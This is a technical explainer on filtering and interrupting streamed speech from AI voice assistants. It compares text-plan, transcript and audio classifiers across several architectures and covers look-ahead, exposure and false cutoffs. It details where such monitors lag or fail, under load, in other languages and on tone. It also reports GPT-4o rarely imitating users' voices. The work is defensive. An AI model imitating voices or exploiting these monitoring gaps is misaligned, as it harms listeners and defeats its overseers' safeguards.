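# Moderating and Interrupting AI Speech as It Is Spoken

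## How a voice assistant produces speech, and why speech cannot be withdrawn

A voice assistant is a program that listens to a person and answers aloud. Most current ones start playing an answer before they have finished producing it. Suppose a caller asks about painkillers and, halfway through the second sentence of the answer, a program monitoring the reply detects that the assistant is about to suggest a dangerous dose. The monitoring program can silence the loudspeaker, make the assistant apologise or end the call, but the caller has already heard half the sentence.

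A chat window, unlike a voice assistant, can delete a paragraph after showing it and put a notice in its place. A quick reader may have seen the paragraph, but nobody can reread or copy it afterwards. ChatGPT Voice, OpenAI's spoken version of ChatGPT, produces both audio and an on-screen transcript. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that the newest message in the transcript stays provisional, so its text, its timing and even its speaker can change as more speech arrives. The audio has no provisional state, and OpenAI's developer guide *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* warns that corrective instructions "cannot retract audio the caller has already heard".

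The watching program in the example is an output filter, an automatic check on what a system is saying or about to say. Developers first train the model to refuse or to answer safely, and the filter is there to catch what the training misses. Some cases get past the training. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) gives the newest voice model 0.82 out of 1 for how it handles emotional reliance on AI in recordings from real users. OpenAI picked those recordings because older models handled them badly, so the score doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

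A developer can run the filter before the listener hears the audio or while the audio plays. Running it before usually means a hold, a deliberate delay while the filter checks the audio. The delay is a serious drawback in conversation, because people take turns within a fraction of a second and a longer gap feels sluggish. Running the filter during playback adds no delay, but the listener hears whatever plays before the filter reacts and the sound stops. The amount heard, measured in seconds or words, is the exposure. Both arrangements can also produce a false cutoff, an interruption of acceptable speech.

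Many systems generate speech faster than a loudspeaker plays it, so the end of a reply may already be on a server or phone while the listener is still hearing the beginning. Look-ahead is the length of this lead, excluding any deliberate delay. A filter can use this time to check upcoming speech without making the listener wait. The amount of look-ahead, and whether it consists of text or finished audio, depends on the system's design. There are four main designs, and OpenAI has used three of them in ChatGPT Voice, one after another.

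### A chain of three models

The original ChatGPT Voice was a cascaded system. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes how a speech-to-text model transcribed the user's speech, a large language model wrote a response, and a text-to-speech model converted the response into audio. The text-to-speech model outputs a waveform, the series of numbers that drives a loudspeaker. The waveform enters a queue on the user's device, which plays it in order.

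A filter can run after each stage in the chain. After the language model, it can check the text plan, which is the text of a reply, or of its next part, that exists before the matching audio. After the text-to-speech model, an audio classifier can judge the sound directly, including whose voice it is, what tone it has and whether it contains music. The queue contains nothing new to check, but software can still withhold audio there if an earlier check has rejected it.

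A chained system can validate a complete reply before speaking any of it, as OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* points out. If the filter recognises a problem in the text, the listener never hears it. But the listener has to wait for the whole reply to be generated and then checked. OpenAI already calls this generation's responses slow and stilted, with long pauses, so listeners had little patience for further delay.

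Developers who want a faster chain split the reply into pieces. *Ottilie* (2026) describes a virtual host for live shopping broadcasts that sends each sentence to speech as soon as it is complete. Together with a low-latency broadcast mode and a cap of 100 tokens (word pieces) per reply, this cut the delay between a viewer's message and the audible answer from about 40 seconds to about 10. The developers put an output gate on every audible path: model replies, fallback lines, chat messages read aloud, and viewers' names. If they filtered only the model's replies, the host could still say an obscene user name aloud.

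When a system speaks sentence by sentence, the gate passes the opening of a reply before the rest exists. But the queue of synthesised sentences waiting to be spoken can grow long. *Ottilie* issued captions when the system synthesised each sentence, and they ran more than ten seconds ahead of the voice, so the developers had to delay them to match. A filter could have used that time to inspect both the words and the finished audio before the voice reached them.

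### A thinker and a talker

A thinker-talker model joins writing and speaking more tightly than the chain does. One part writes the reply as text, and another turns the text into speech as it arrives. Alibaba's Qwen group introduced the design with Qwen2.5-Omni. ChatGPT Voice went straight from the chain to a single model, so Qwen's later models serve as the example here.

The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a version in which the Thinker produces text one token at a time. The Talker uses that text to produce one frame of audio tokens per step. These tokens are numerical codes that stand for 80 milliseconds of sound. The Talker predicts the frame's first code, and a small helper network fills in the rest, which carry finer acoustic detail. A decoder immediately turns the frame into a waveform, because the only other frames it needs are earlier ones. At any moment,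 the system may hold text that has not been turned into codes, codes that have not been turned into a waveform, and waveform that has not been played.

The natural place for a filter is between the Thinker and the Talker. The Qwen Team deliberately stopped feeding the Talker the Thinker's internal representations of the text. The team says this lets outside modules, such as safety filters, intervene on the words before the Talker voices them. In a later model, described in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), also by the Qwen Team, text and speech tokens share a single stream. The ratio of speech to text so far may never exceed the ratio for the whole item, so speech cannot get proportionally ahead of the text. The rule doesn't guarantee a particular margin, so a filter that reads the text may have less time at some points than at others.

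The total time available depends on the generation speed. Qwen3-Omni takes roughly 37 milliseconds to compute one frame, which holds 80 milliseconds of sound. The Thinker takes about 13 of those milliseconds, the Talker 7, and the remaining codes and the waveform 17. Newer models are faster still. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) reports that speech from the developers' public interface, timed from the user's side, arrived about 6.5 times faster than it plays. The table compares the three generations, and its last column assumes that playback starts with the first piece of audio and never pauses.

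| Model | First sound after the user's request | Time to generate one second of speech | Unplayed speech after one second of playback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni (September 2025) | 0.23 s, theoretical | 0.47 s | 1.1 s |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash (April 2026) | 0.24 s, theoretical | 0.18 s | 4.6 s |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash-Realtime (September 2026) | 0.98 s, measured over a network | 0.15 s | 5.5 s |

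A lead of five seconds after one second of speech gives a filter a lot to work with, but the lead shrinks as load increases. With six simultaneous requests, Qwen3-Omni needs 0.66 seconds of computing per second of speech, and its lead after one second drops to about half a second. A safeguard that relies on look-ahead would therefore be weakest when the service is busiest.

At the start of a reply, the audio has no lead over playback, because the device plays the first piece as soon as it arrives. For a six-second spoken question, *Qwen3.8-Omni* delivered its first text after 0.59 seconds and its first audio after 0.98 seconds, and it averaged about 85 text tokens per second. If it generates text at that rate from the start, about 33 tokens exist before the first sound, which is enough for a sentence or two. A text filter could therefore check the opening before the listener hears it, but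 an audio filter could do so only if the developer delayed playback.

### One model that speaks in turns

The second generation of ChatGPT Voice, Advanced Voice Mode, arrived in 2024 and ran on GPT-4o, an end-to-end speech model in which one network takes in audio and produces audio. It still waited for the user to stop speaking before it began. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives an average response time of 320 milliseconds, about as fast as people reply in conversation.

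Such a model need not write the reply down before speaking it, so there may be no text plan for a filter to read. A filter can instead read an output transcript, which is text produced alongside or after the audio by the speech model itself or by a separate speech recogniser. For Advanced Voice Mode, OpenAI therefore ran its existing moderation model over transcripts of both the user's speech and the assistant's, and blocked the output for certain severe categories. It also built filters to detect and block music, and ran an audio classifier during generation to block the output if the voice stopped matching the preset voice the user had chosen. This classifier is a streaming classifier, a model that judges a reply while it is still being produced.

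The voice check addressed a problem found in testing, where GPT-4o had on rare occasions started imitating the user's voice. A transcript would not have revealed this, and the words could be entirely harmless.

OpenAI also sells this kind of model to developers through its Realtime API. The server sends audio in small chunks and the transcript separately in fragments. OpenAI's documentation notes that the server produces audio faster than real time, so the user's device may hold speech it has not yet played. One developer complained in a forum post titled *Realtime API is extremely fast* that the command to cancel a response had become redundant, because the whole reply arrived before playback caught up. Stopping the model is therefore separate from stopping playback, and once the model has finished, a filter can keep the user from hearing the rest only by stopping playback.

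Which software can stop the audio depends on the connection. OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* explains that with WebRTC, the standard for live calls in web browsers, and SIP, its counterpart for telephony, the server manages the buffer of outgoing audio and tracks how much has played. With a WebSocket, a plain two-way data connection, the developer's own software manages playback and has to stop it. The guide adds that the model lacks the information to align transcript and audio precisely. A filter that finds a forbidden phrase in the transcript therefore cannot determine exactly when the phrase will play, and has to cut the audio early or risk cutting it late.

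### Listening and speaking at once

GPT-Live replaced Advanced Voice Mode as the standard ChatGPT Voice in July 2026. It is full-duplex, which means it can listen and speak at the same time, without fixed turns. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, in the weekly AI newsletter *The Batch*, compares the change to moving from a walkie-talkie to a telephone. Moshi, a research model from the French laboratory Kyutai, already worked this way in 2024. GPT-Live brought full-duplex speech to a very large audience, since more than 150 million people a week use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features.

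Many times per second, the model chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. It probably generates less speech ahead of playback as a result, because the caller's next word may make that speech obsolete. Uberti and Malkani describe a system that minimises buffering and must deliver every frame of audio on schedule. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that OpenAI disclosed no latency measurements at launch, so it is hard to state exactly how far generation runs ahead of playback. OpenAI warns developers that a second of audio may still be in the player's queue when the server has finished generating.

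A full-duplex system produces text too, but it is less orderly. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* describes an output transcript made of fragments with approximate times, which can arrive unevenly and may hold only part of a sentence. No signal marks the end of a spoken turn. GPT-Live also passes harder questions to a reasoning model (GPT-5.5 at launch) and speaks the text that model returns. A developer can and should check this text before passing it to GPT-Live, but the check covers only part of what the caller hears, because GPT-Live keeps talking while the other model works and may paraphrase the result.

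OpenAI runs most of its system alongside the live voice path rather than in it. Justin Uberti, who heads the company's realtime work, told InfoQ in *OpenAI Details GPT-Live’s Architecture for Continuous Stateful Voice Interaction* (2026) that the live path runs only the media pipeline and the model, and that the team had to rethink how to feed voice data to its safety systems. Slow work elsewhere therefore cannot make the assistant stutter, but a safety check that runs alongside the live path cannot hold words back until it finishes. OpenAI says that the system checks inputs and outputs as the conversation unfolds, and that it can steer or interrupt the response, play a spoken safety message or end the call. Because these measures act on speech already in progress, the user may hear some harmful speech before they take effect.

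Uberti and Malkani report that parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still operate on separate user and assistant messages, so a server has to divide overlapping speech into turns. The record is fragmented if the server marks a boundary too early, but waiting delays everything that depends on the finished message.

Developers who build on GPT-Live can instead check speech before the user hears it, by buffering the audio in their own player, waiting for each segment's transcript, and playing only the segments that pass. OpenAI describes this procedure but warns that it adds latency, and recommends monitoring during the conversation for most applications. With either method, the important control is over playback. LiveKit, whose software connects voice models to applications, notes that an application can stop the audio it plays to the user, but GPT-Live keeps producing speech until it stops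 on its own.

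## Choosing what to check: the planned text, the transcript or the sound

A filter can check the planned text, the output transcript or the sound itself, and the problems it can detect depend on which it checks. The planned text leaves the most time to act but contains little about how the words will sound. The sound includes everything the listener will hear, but a classifier needs a stretch of it before it can judge, and in many systems that stretch is already playing by then.

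| Harm | Text plan | Output transcript | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions | Detectable before anyone hears them | Detectable, often during playback | Detectable if the classifier has learned to recognise words |
| Private data, such as an address | Detectable before anyone hears it | Detectable, unless the transcript garbles a name or number | Hard to detect without a transcript |
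| Wrong or cloned voice | Not detectable | Not detectable | Detectable after a second or more |
| Sexual or threatening tone | Only if the plan includes speaking instructions | Not detectable if the words are harmless | Detectable |
| Music | Lyrics, or an instruction to sing | Lyrics only | Detectable |
| Non-speech sounds, such as a scream | Only if the plan contains a marker for the sound | Rarely detectable | Detectable |

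### Filtering the text before the voice

The planned text is the best signal for detecting harmful words, because a filter can reject a sentence before it becomes audio. Developers can also reuse classifiers built for chat. Roblox, the gaming platform, publishes one that detects private data and covers 189 languages. It scores 89% on F1, a measure that combines the share of violations a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The classifier considers the surrounding conversation, because a message can be ambiguous on its own. A filter that receives a spoken reply one sentence at a time needs the earlier sentences for the same reason.

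In a Thinker-Talker model, the filter checks the text passing from the Thinker to the Talker. It collects tokens until they form a unit such as a sentence, then runs a classifier on that unit. If the unit passes, the filter forwards it to the Talker. If it fails, the filter withholds it, stops the Thinker and sends the Talker a replacement, such as a short refusal. The listener hears the replacement instead, in the assistant's usual voice.

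The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* describes a design in which a filter could replace text as well as block it, because outside modules can supply text to the Talker. The Qwen Team presents this as an option, so a developer still has to build the filter and measure how well it works. Waiting for a full sentence takes little time. With one user, the Thinker generates about 75 tokens per second, so a 15-token sentence takes 0.2 seconds. With six simultaneous requests, it takes just under 0.3 seconds. The classifier's running time adds to this delay.

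If the filter replaces a sentence in the audio, it also has to correct the conversation history, which both the Thinker and the Talker use. Otherwise, the Thinker may continue from a sentence that the listener never heard.

Besides the text, the Talker receives features of the user's audio and video, which are harder to control. The Qwen Team kept these so that a spoken translation, for example, can preserve the original speaker's rhythm and vocal quality. The same approved sentence can therefore sound different between conversations, and a text filter cannot detect whether the voice has become too similar to the user's. The Talker has its own system prompt, separate from the Thinker's, so a developer can at least request a neutral style.

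Some planned text also specifies how the words should be spoken. JD.com's *JoyAI-Talker* (2026) describes a system whose Thinker can put a tagged, plain-language speaking instruction before the reply, covering emotion, speed, loudness and voice quality. The Thinker can also mark places in the text for ten kinds of vocal event, including laughter, sighs and coughs. The system keeps each instruction with its text while streaming, so a filter can check both together before any sound is generated. The filter could then stop the assistant from speaking a harmless sentence in a sexual whisper.

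The instruction is optional, though. Without one, the Talker infers a style from the words and their context, and the filter has no description of the delivery to check. A developer could insert a neutral instruction whenever the Thinker omits one, but the plan would still record only the requested delivery, and the Talker may produce something else. For voice identity, JD.com's developers instead trained the deployed Talker on a single voice and removed the instruction that would select another.

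A filter also has to identify which text the Talker will voice. In *Mini-Omni-Reasoner*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a Thinker for spoken maths problems to alternate between two tokens of its answer and eight tokens of silent reasoning. Only the answer tokens become speech. A filter that read the raw stream would receive every sentence of the answer in two-token pieces, and it might block a reply because of reasoning the listener would never hear. It has to use the control markers in the stream to separate the answer from the reasoning.

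The reasoning could still give an early warning, because Xie and colleagues built their training data so that each reasoning step comes before the words that depend on it. But a model may mention a dangerous option in its reasoning in order to reject it, so using the reasoning to trigger a closer check of the answer seems safer than using it to cut off the speech.

### What a transcript adds and leaves out

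If there is no planned text, a filter that checks the words needs a transcript of the output. The speech model itself may produce one, which avoids running a second model, but the text may not match the voice. A separate speech recogniser transcribes the audio that the listener will hear, so it provides an independent check, but it takes time to run and makes mistakes.

Those mistakes matter because most text classifiers are trained on clean writing. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) addressed this by converting training text into speech and back into text, so that its classifier learned from typical recognition errors. The classifier's average accuracy on two sets of spoken clips rose from 0.917 to 0.948. The language spoken made a larger difference. After training on English labels alone, the classifier had an F1 of 0.86 in English, 0.69 in French and 0.56 in Hindi. A developer who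 tests a transcript filter only in English would overestimate how well it protects speakers of other languages.

A transcript also leaves out the delivery, which affects safety tests as well as filters. To test GPT-4o, OpenAI converted existing text prompts to speech. Except in tests of the voice itself, it scored only the words of the answers, so a reply with safe words and a menacing delivery would have passed. By this measure, GPT-4o scored 0.93 for safety in speech and 0.95 in text. OpenAI acknowledges that generated audio can contain background noise, sound effects or an unexpected voice that the text doesn't capture.

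### GPT-4o's layers and its voice classifier

The 2024 safeguards for GPT-4o's Advanced Voice Mode combined transcript moderation with audio checks for music and unapproved voices, so each check covered something the others could miss.

OpenAI treated erotic and violent speech more strictly than other content, because hearing it may affect people more than reading the same words. If the transcript of the user's request contained erotic or violent language, the system blocked the reply. This check runs before the assistant speaks, so when it works the listener hears nothing disallowed, but it cannot catch an erotic reply to an innocent request. For copyrighted material, OpenAI adapted some of its text filters to audio conversations and added the music filters. During the limited alpha test, it also instructed the model not to sing.

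OpenAI tested the voice classifier on other preset voices, on clips in which the model had copied a voice from the user's prompt, and on various human recordings. Recall was 1.0 in English and in other languages. Precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages.

Recall is the share of wrong-voice conversations that the classifier flagged, so a recall of 1.0 means it missed none in the test. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that contained a wrong voice, so a precision of 0.96 means about 4 in 100 flags were false.

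Precision would probably be lower in everyday use, because it depends on how common wrong voices are, and OpenAI reports that GPT-4o imitated users only rarely. If half the test conversations contained a wrong voice, a precision of 0.96 would mean that the classifier flagged about 4% of the acceptable conversations. If only one real conversation in a thousand contained a wrong voice, the same classifier would raise about 42 false alarms for every correct one. These proportions are invented, because OpenAI did not publish the make-up of its test, but any classifier for a rare fault has this problem. OpenAI acknowledged that it was disconnecting more non-English conversations than necessary.

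Neither measure shows how much the listener hears before the audio stops. A classifier that flags a cloned voice after five seconds has the same recall as one that flags it after half a second, although the listener hears ten times as much. Developers testing such a safeguard also need to measure the time from the first sound that should have been blocked until the audio stops.

The voice problem may have become less urgent since then. In 2026, red teamers, who deliberately try to make a system misbehave, tested GPT-Live without its system-level safeguards. OpenAI says the model already complied with policy on voice cloning and impersonation. The company used the early findings to focus on areas such as sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI gives no accuracy figures for the filters that run on GPT-Live's speech, so there is no newer equivalent of the 2024 results.

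### Harmful tone with harmless words

A voice classifier like OpenAI's checks who seems to be speaking, so it would pass the correct voice speaking in a threatening way. *Beyond Content* (Ba, Yi and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset for studying this kind of harm, with 32,561 English clips, each labelled by where the harm lies. In 6,728 of them, the words are harmless and only the delivery is objectionable, because it is sarcastic, frightening or sexual.

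The researchers trained a classifier, ToxiAlert, to classify speech from the waveform without a transcript. One part predicts the type of harm, and another predicts whether the harm comes from the words, the delivery or both. On the clips where only the delivery was harmful, it correctly classified 98% of the sexual speech, 98% of the horror and 92% of the sarcasm.

General audio-language models, which take in sound and answer questions about it, had great difficulty recognising that the delivery was at fault. On that task, ToxiAlert had an F1 of 83%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 20% and GPT-4o Audio less than 1%. The comparison favours ToxiAlert because Ba and colleagues trained it on clips from the same collection and gave the other models only a prompt. Both general models are also old by now.

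A classifier could also score well on the tone-only clips partly by recognising the characters who speak them. To make many of these clips, the researchers had GPT-4o write harmless sentences and a speech synthesiser read them in the voices of characters likely to sound sinister or suggestive. Recognising characters won't help with an assistant that has one preset voice, as most do, so a developer should test a tone classifier on that voice, with both acceptable and unacceptable deliveries of the same sentences. Somebody also has to decide which deliveries are unacceptable, since warmth, whispering and sarcasm are all acceptable in some products.

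### AudioGuard: judging sound and meaning separately

Some harms depend on the voice and the words together. A sexual sentence that some products may allow in an adult's voice is unacceptable in a child's voice in any product. Political misinformation is more harmful in a well-known politician's voice. A filter for such cases has to combine information from the transcript and the audio.

One solution is to have a large audio-language model judge the audio. Kang and colleagues argue against this because training a single judge requires many recordings labelled for both sound and meaning, which are expensive to produce. They also argue that different products need different rules. A voice-cloning service mainly has to recognise people whose voices are off limits, while a voice-chat service mainly has to check the words. Changing a single model's prompt for each use can make its judgements unreliable.

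AudioGuard therefore has two parts, which can run in parallel. SoundGuard analyses the waveform and scores it for a set of cues, including a child's voice, the voices of more than 6,000 public figures, gunfire, distress and sexual sounds. ContentGuard transcribes the speech with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and passes the transcript to a small language model that scores it for 15 categories of harmful content.

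Simple rules then combine the scores. For example, a rule can block the audio when the scores for a child's voice and for sexual content both reach their thresholds. A developer can see which cue triggered a block, and can change a rule without retraining either model. Developers need to choose the thresholds carefully because they strongly affect accuracy. Average accuracy on the researchers' own test sets was 0.87 with both thresholds at 0.5, but fell to 0.36 with both at 0.1 and to 0.40 with both at 0.9.

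Kang and colleagues built a benchmark of 13,535 English clips and translated part of it into 16 more languages. One part tests combinations of voice and content, another tests non-speech sounds, and a third contains realistic attempts to misuse the voice generator ElevenLabs. The benchmark also includes acceptable clips that a filter might wrongly flag, such as a siren in a film. The researchers added four existing test collections, most of which cover harmful speech and attacks on audio models. For clips with speech, a filter scored a point only if it classified both the sound and the content correctly.

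| Test | AudioGuard | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of voice and content | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Non-speech sounds | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| ElevenLabs misuse | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Average, including the four outside collections | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Time per clip | 1.4 s | 3.2 s | 2.5 s |

The largest gap, in the first row, comes almost entirely from the voice. Gemini 3 judged the content correctly in 93% of those clips, about the same as AudioGuard. In about 58% of the clips, it got the content right but the voice wrong (93% minus its joint score). The test prompt asked for the name of any celebrity who seemed to be speaking, and a model may refuse to name a speaker even when it could. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices. The low scores may therefore partly reflect a privacy rule.

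An output filter for an assistant has an easier task, because it only has to check whether a voice matches a known preset. AudioGuard's advantage at naming celebrities doesn't show that it would be better at matching presets.

Some of the scores also conflict. On the ElevenLabs clips, AudioGuard's joint score is 0.89, but SoundGuard's score for the sound alone is 0.79. A filter cannot get both halves right more often than it gets one half right, so at least one score must be wrong or calculated differently. The case for separating sound from meaning doesn't depend on these two scores, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The timings aren't directly comparable either, because the researchers ran AudioGuard on their own hardware and reached the commercial models over a network.

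For live speech, the main gap is that Kang and colleagues report no test on partial or streamed audio. A developer who wanted to run AudioGuard during a reply would have to measure its delay and its accuracy on short pieces of audio.

Other researchers are still working on a single model that can judge every kind of content. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) presents one that reasons about text, images, video and audio. Its 7-billion-parameter version averages 86% at detecting harmful requests but only 73% at the harder task of detecting harmful responses, which is what an output filter has to do.

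### How much sound a classifier needs

A classifier's window is the stretch of sound it classifies at once. If the system plays audio as soon as it is generated, the listener may hear most of a window before the classifier produces a result. Text divides naturally into sentences, but *SentGuard* (2026), which describes a sentence-by-sentence text filter, notes that harmful audio may unfold without such boundaries. The developer therefore has to choose the window's length, and short windows make the classifier less accurate.

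Roblox moderates live conversations between players with a classifier that takes in raw audio. According to *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024), the company chose a 15-second window because three-quarters of the utterances in its voice chat were shorter than that. Its fastest model needed 50 milliseconds of computing per second of sound, or about 0.75 seconds for a full window. Nearly all the delay comes from collecting the audio, so a faster computer would hardly reduce it.

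Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026) reports that the third version of the classifier catches 61% of violations when it wrongly flags 1% of acceptable speech. The reported share varies widely by language and is 75% for Polish, 68% for English and 30% for Greek. If the classifier had the same false-alarm rate on an assistant's speech and judged it in 15-second windows, it would interrupt acceptable speech about once every 25 minutes. Roblox uses the results to warn players and to penalize them if they persist. A delay of several seconds matters much less for those uses than for stopping a sentence.

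An audio classifier may also learn little about how words are spoken. To train the first version of its classifier, Roblox transcribed recordings automatically and labelled them with its existing text filter. A model trained on such labels learns mainly to recognise forbidden words without a transcript. Skipping the transcript saves time, but the model won't reliably detect permitted words spoken in a threatening way. Most of the training data for the third version still has machine-made labels, although Roblox has added 29,000 hours with human labels.

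Identifying a voice takes less audio than checking for abuse, but it is still difficult with only one second. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a system's threshold is set so that it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects speakers equally often. In *Beyond Short Segments* (2026), a standard model's rate rose from 2.4% on three-second clips to 18.4% on one-second clips. A model designed for short speech had a rate of 8.3% on the one-second clips.

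*DAME* (2026) reports lower error rates on a test closer to an assistant's situation, in which a one-second clip is compared with a five-second reference recording. Its new method reduced a standard model's error rate from 4.3% to 3.3%. Even at 3.3%, checking every second of speech would raise a false alarm about twice a minute. Interrupting only when several checks in a row fail to match the preset voice would prevent most of these false interruptions, but the listener would hear more of a wrong voice. These tests used recordings of many different people, and a classifier built for one synthetic voice may do better.

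A voice can also change gradually during a reply. *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divided clips into three parts and compared each part with the next. A language model that received only the similarity scores detected changes with an F1 of 91%, against 62% for a fixed threshold. The test had just 128 clips, each 9 to 40 seconds long, and the method needed the complete clip. For an assistant, it makes more sense to compare each new piece with the preset voice, because small changes from one piece to the next can add up to a different speaker.

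Detectors of synthetic speech, often sold as protection against voice cloning, don't help moderate what an assistant says, because all of its speech is synthetic. They too are more accurate on longer clips. The best version in *Fake-Mamba* (2025) had an error rate of 9.8% on clips under three seconds and 2.7% on clips over six.

### Which signals to use

For harm in the words, a filter should check the earliest text that determines what the assistant will say. For a wrong voice, a harmful tone, music or other sounds, it should check the audio and treat any speaking instructions as an early warning. Harm that depends on both the words and the sound requires two checks and a rule that combines their results. Where possible, developers should also remove abilities the product doesn't need, since a speech generator with only one voice is less likely to produce a wrong one.

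In a cascaded system, most of the checking should be done on the planned text. The synthesiser usually has a fixed voice and reads aloud the text it receives, so an audio classifier mainly catches faults. The classifier matters more if the synthesiser can clone voices or takes style instructions.

A thinker-talker model needs a text filter between its two parts, and the filter should check the speaking instructions as well as the words. If the Talker also receives the user's audio, as Qwen3-Omni's does, the developer should add a check on the voice it produces. The system's look-ahead may let that check finish before playback.

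When an end-to-end model has no text plan, the system has to check the words in the output transcript and use an audio classifier for everything else. Checking the user's request is more valuable here than in the other designs, because it may be the only check that finishes before the assistant starts to speak.

The same applies to a full-duplex model, and the filter should also check any text that another model supplies for it to speak.

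## How far the text can stand for the voice

Text is much easier to supervise than sound. With text, developers can reuse chat classifiers and check a reply before it becomes audio, and reviewers can search thousands of conversations for a phrase without listening to any of them. OpenAI applies the same monitoring, review and enforcement systems to GPT-Live as to its text models, and uses them to detect abuse and measure how common a problem is.

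Text also makes tests easier to score. *TELEVAL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for spoken conversation, mainly in Chinese. GPT-4o grades the written version of each open-ended reply, and on a sample of replies its grades correlated with those of human raters at more than 0.77.

All of these uses assume that the text matches the voice. How far that is true depends on where the text comes from.

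| Text | When it exists | What it can show about the speech | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text plan | Before the matching audio | Which words the voice is supposed to speak | The voice may skip, repeat or garble them |
| Text generated jointly with the audio | At about the same time | Which words the model wrote while speaking | The audio may not follow the text |
| Text from a speech recogniser | After the audio | Which words the recogniser detected in the actual sound | It arrives late and contains recognition errors |
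| Written reasoning | Before or during the speech | Sometimes, why the model chose an answer | It may contain neither the words of the answer nor the real reason for it |

### How closely speech follows text

Li and colleagues directly measured how closely the written and spoken versions of twelve models' replies matched. They transcribed the spoken version with a speech recogniser and calculated the error rate between the transcript and the written version, in characters for Chinese and in words for English. The consistency score is 100% minus that error rate. The safety score in the last column comes from the written replies alone.

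| Model | Speech-text consistency | Safety and morality, from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 98.8% | 82.9% |
| LLaMA-Omni2 | 98.2% | 78.0% |
| Freeze-Omni | 98.1% | 87.6% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 98.1% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 97.9% | 90.1% |
| Kimi-Audio | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 95.7% | 87.6% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 94.5% | 92.6% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 94.3% | 91.9% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 91.3% | 95.0% |
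| SpeechGPT-2.0-preview | 83.3% | 76.4% |
| MiMo-Audio-Instruct | 31.6% | 99.4% |

MiMo-Audio, in the last row, has the best safety score of the twelve, but the score is based on its text, which its speech barely matches. Its sound quality was also by far the lowest, so the recogniser may have mistranscribed the speech rather than picked up different words. In either case, the safety score is poor evidence of what a listener would have heard.

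Design explains some of the differences in how well the models' text and voice agree. The two Qwen models, in which a Thinker passes text to a Talker, both score about 98%. Step-Audio 2 mini and MiMo-Audio are end-to-end models that generate text and audio together, and they score 94% and 32%. But GPT-4o is also end-to-end and matches the Qwen models, so a developer can't infer the agreement from the design alone.

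A score of 98% is also hard to interpret. Some of the remaining 2% may be the recogniser's mistakes, in which case the speech is better than the score indicates. The same average could come from two wrong characters in every hundred throughout, or from near-perfect speech in most replies and nonsense in a few. If the voice drops the word "not" from an instruction, it reverses the meaning but hardly changes the score.

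Speech is more likely to differ from its text in long replies. *VocalBench-zh* (2025), a Mandarin benchmark, found that many models kept the two closely aligned in short answers, but several did much worse in longer ones, where the speech repeated phrases, left out fragments or stopped early. An omission can matter for safety even if the full text is acceptable. For example, a text filter may approve advice about a medicine because it ends with a warning, but the speech may then leave the warning out.

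A voice also needs to receive the text slightly in advance. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes a full-duplex system whose talker receives each word a few audio frames before speaking it. On 150 test dialogues, the word error rate between the supplied text and a recogniser's transcript of the speech was 8.8%. Part of that figure comes from missing spaces in the reference texts, so the true error rate is lower. With no lead, the error rate was almost four times as high as with a four-frame lead, and leads longer than a few frames brought no further benefit.

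A system can therefore speak clearly with far less look-ahead than a sentence filter needs. If the frames were 80 milliseconds long, as in Qwen3-Omni, a four-frame lead would last about a third of a second. A developer who wants time to check whole sentences has to provide a longer lead for that purpose.

The most direct way to detect a mismatch is to transcribe the audio and compare the result with the planned text. Another check takes less computation because it needs only a word count and a duration. *DiffuSpeech* (Lou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used speech synthesisers to voice a large set of written replies for training, and rejected any recording slower than 1.5 words per second or faster than 5.5. If a 15-word sentence produces 20 seconds of audio, the voice has probably added or repeated something. However, this check can't detect one wrong word in a sentence of normal length.

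Developers who want to rely on text should measure how closely it matches the speech on their own system, using both short and long replies. They should look at the worst replies as well as the average, and count errors in negations, names and numbers separately. Running the same speech recogniser on clean recordings of known text would show roughly how many of the errors come from the recogniser.

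### When speaking changes the answer

Even if the voice follows the text perfectly, a test of the model in text mode may not show what it would say aloud. *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation* (Tan, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studied two models, Step-Audio 2 mini and Baichuan-Audio, that alternate between text tokens and audio tokens. Each new piece of text depends on the earlier audio as well as the earlier text.

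The researchers gave each model the same spoken maths questions in two modes, one where it only wrote an answer and one where it wrote and spoke at the same time. They scored the written answers in both modes, and also transcribed and scored the speech.

| Model and test | Text only | Text written while speaking | Transcribed speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio 2 mini, Spoken-MQA | 75.3% | 32.5% | 28.7% |
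| Step-Audio 2 mini, GSM8K | 69.2% | 39.5% | 36.2% |
| Baichuan-Audio, Spoken-MQA | 66.3% | 53.9% | 50.1% |
| Baichuan-Audio, GSM8K | 58.2% | 47.8% | 43.8% |

Tan and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns the output-mode gap. It compares answer accuracy in two modes of output and doesn't show whether the text and the sound agree. The gap would be just as large if the voice repeated every word of the text correctly. Developers need to test a safeguard in the mode they will deploy, because a model that answers well in writing may answer badly when it also has to speak.

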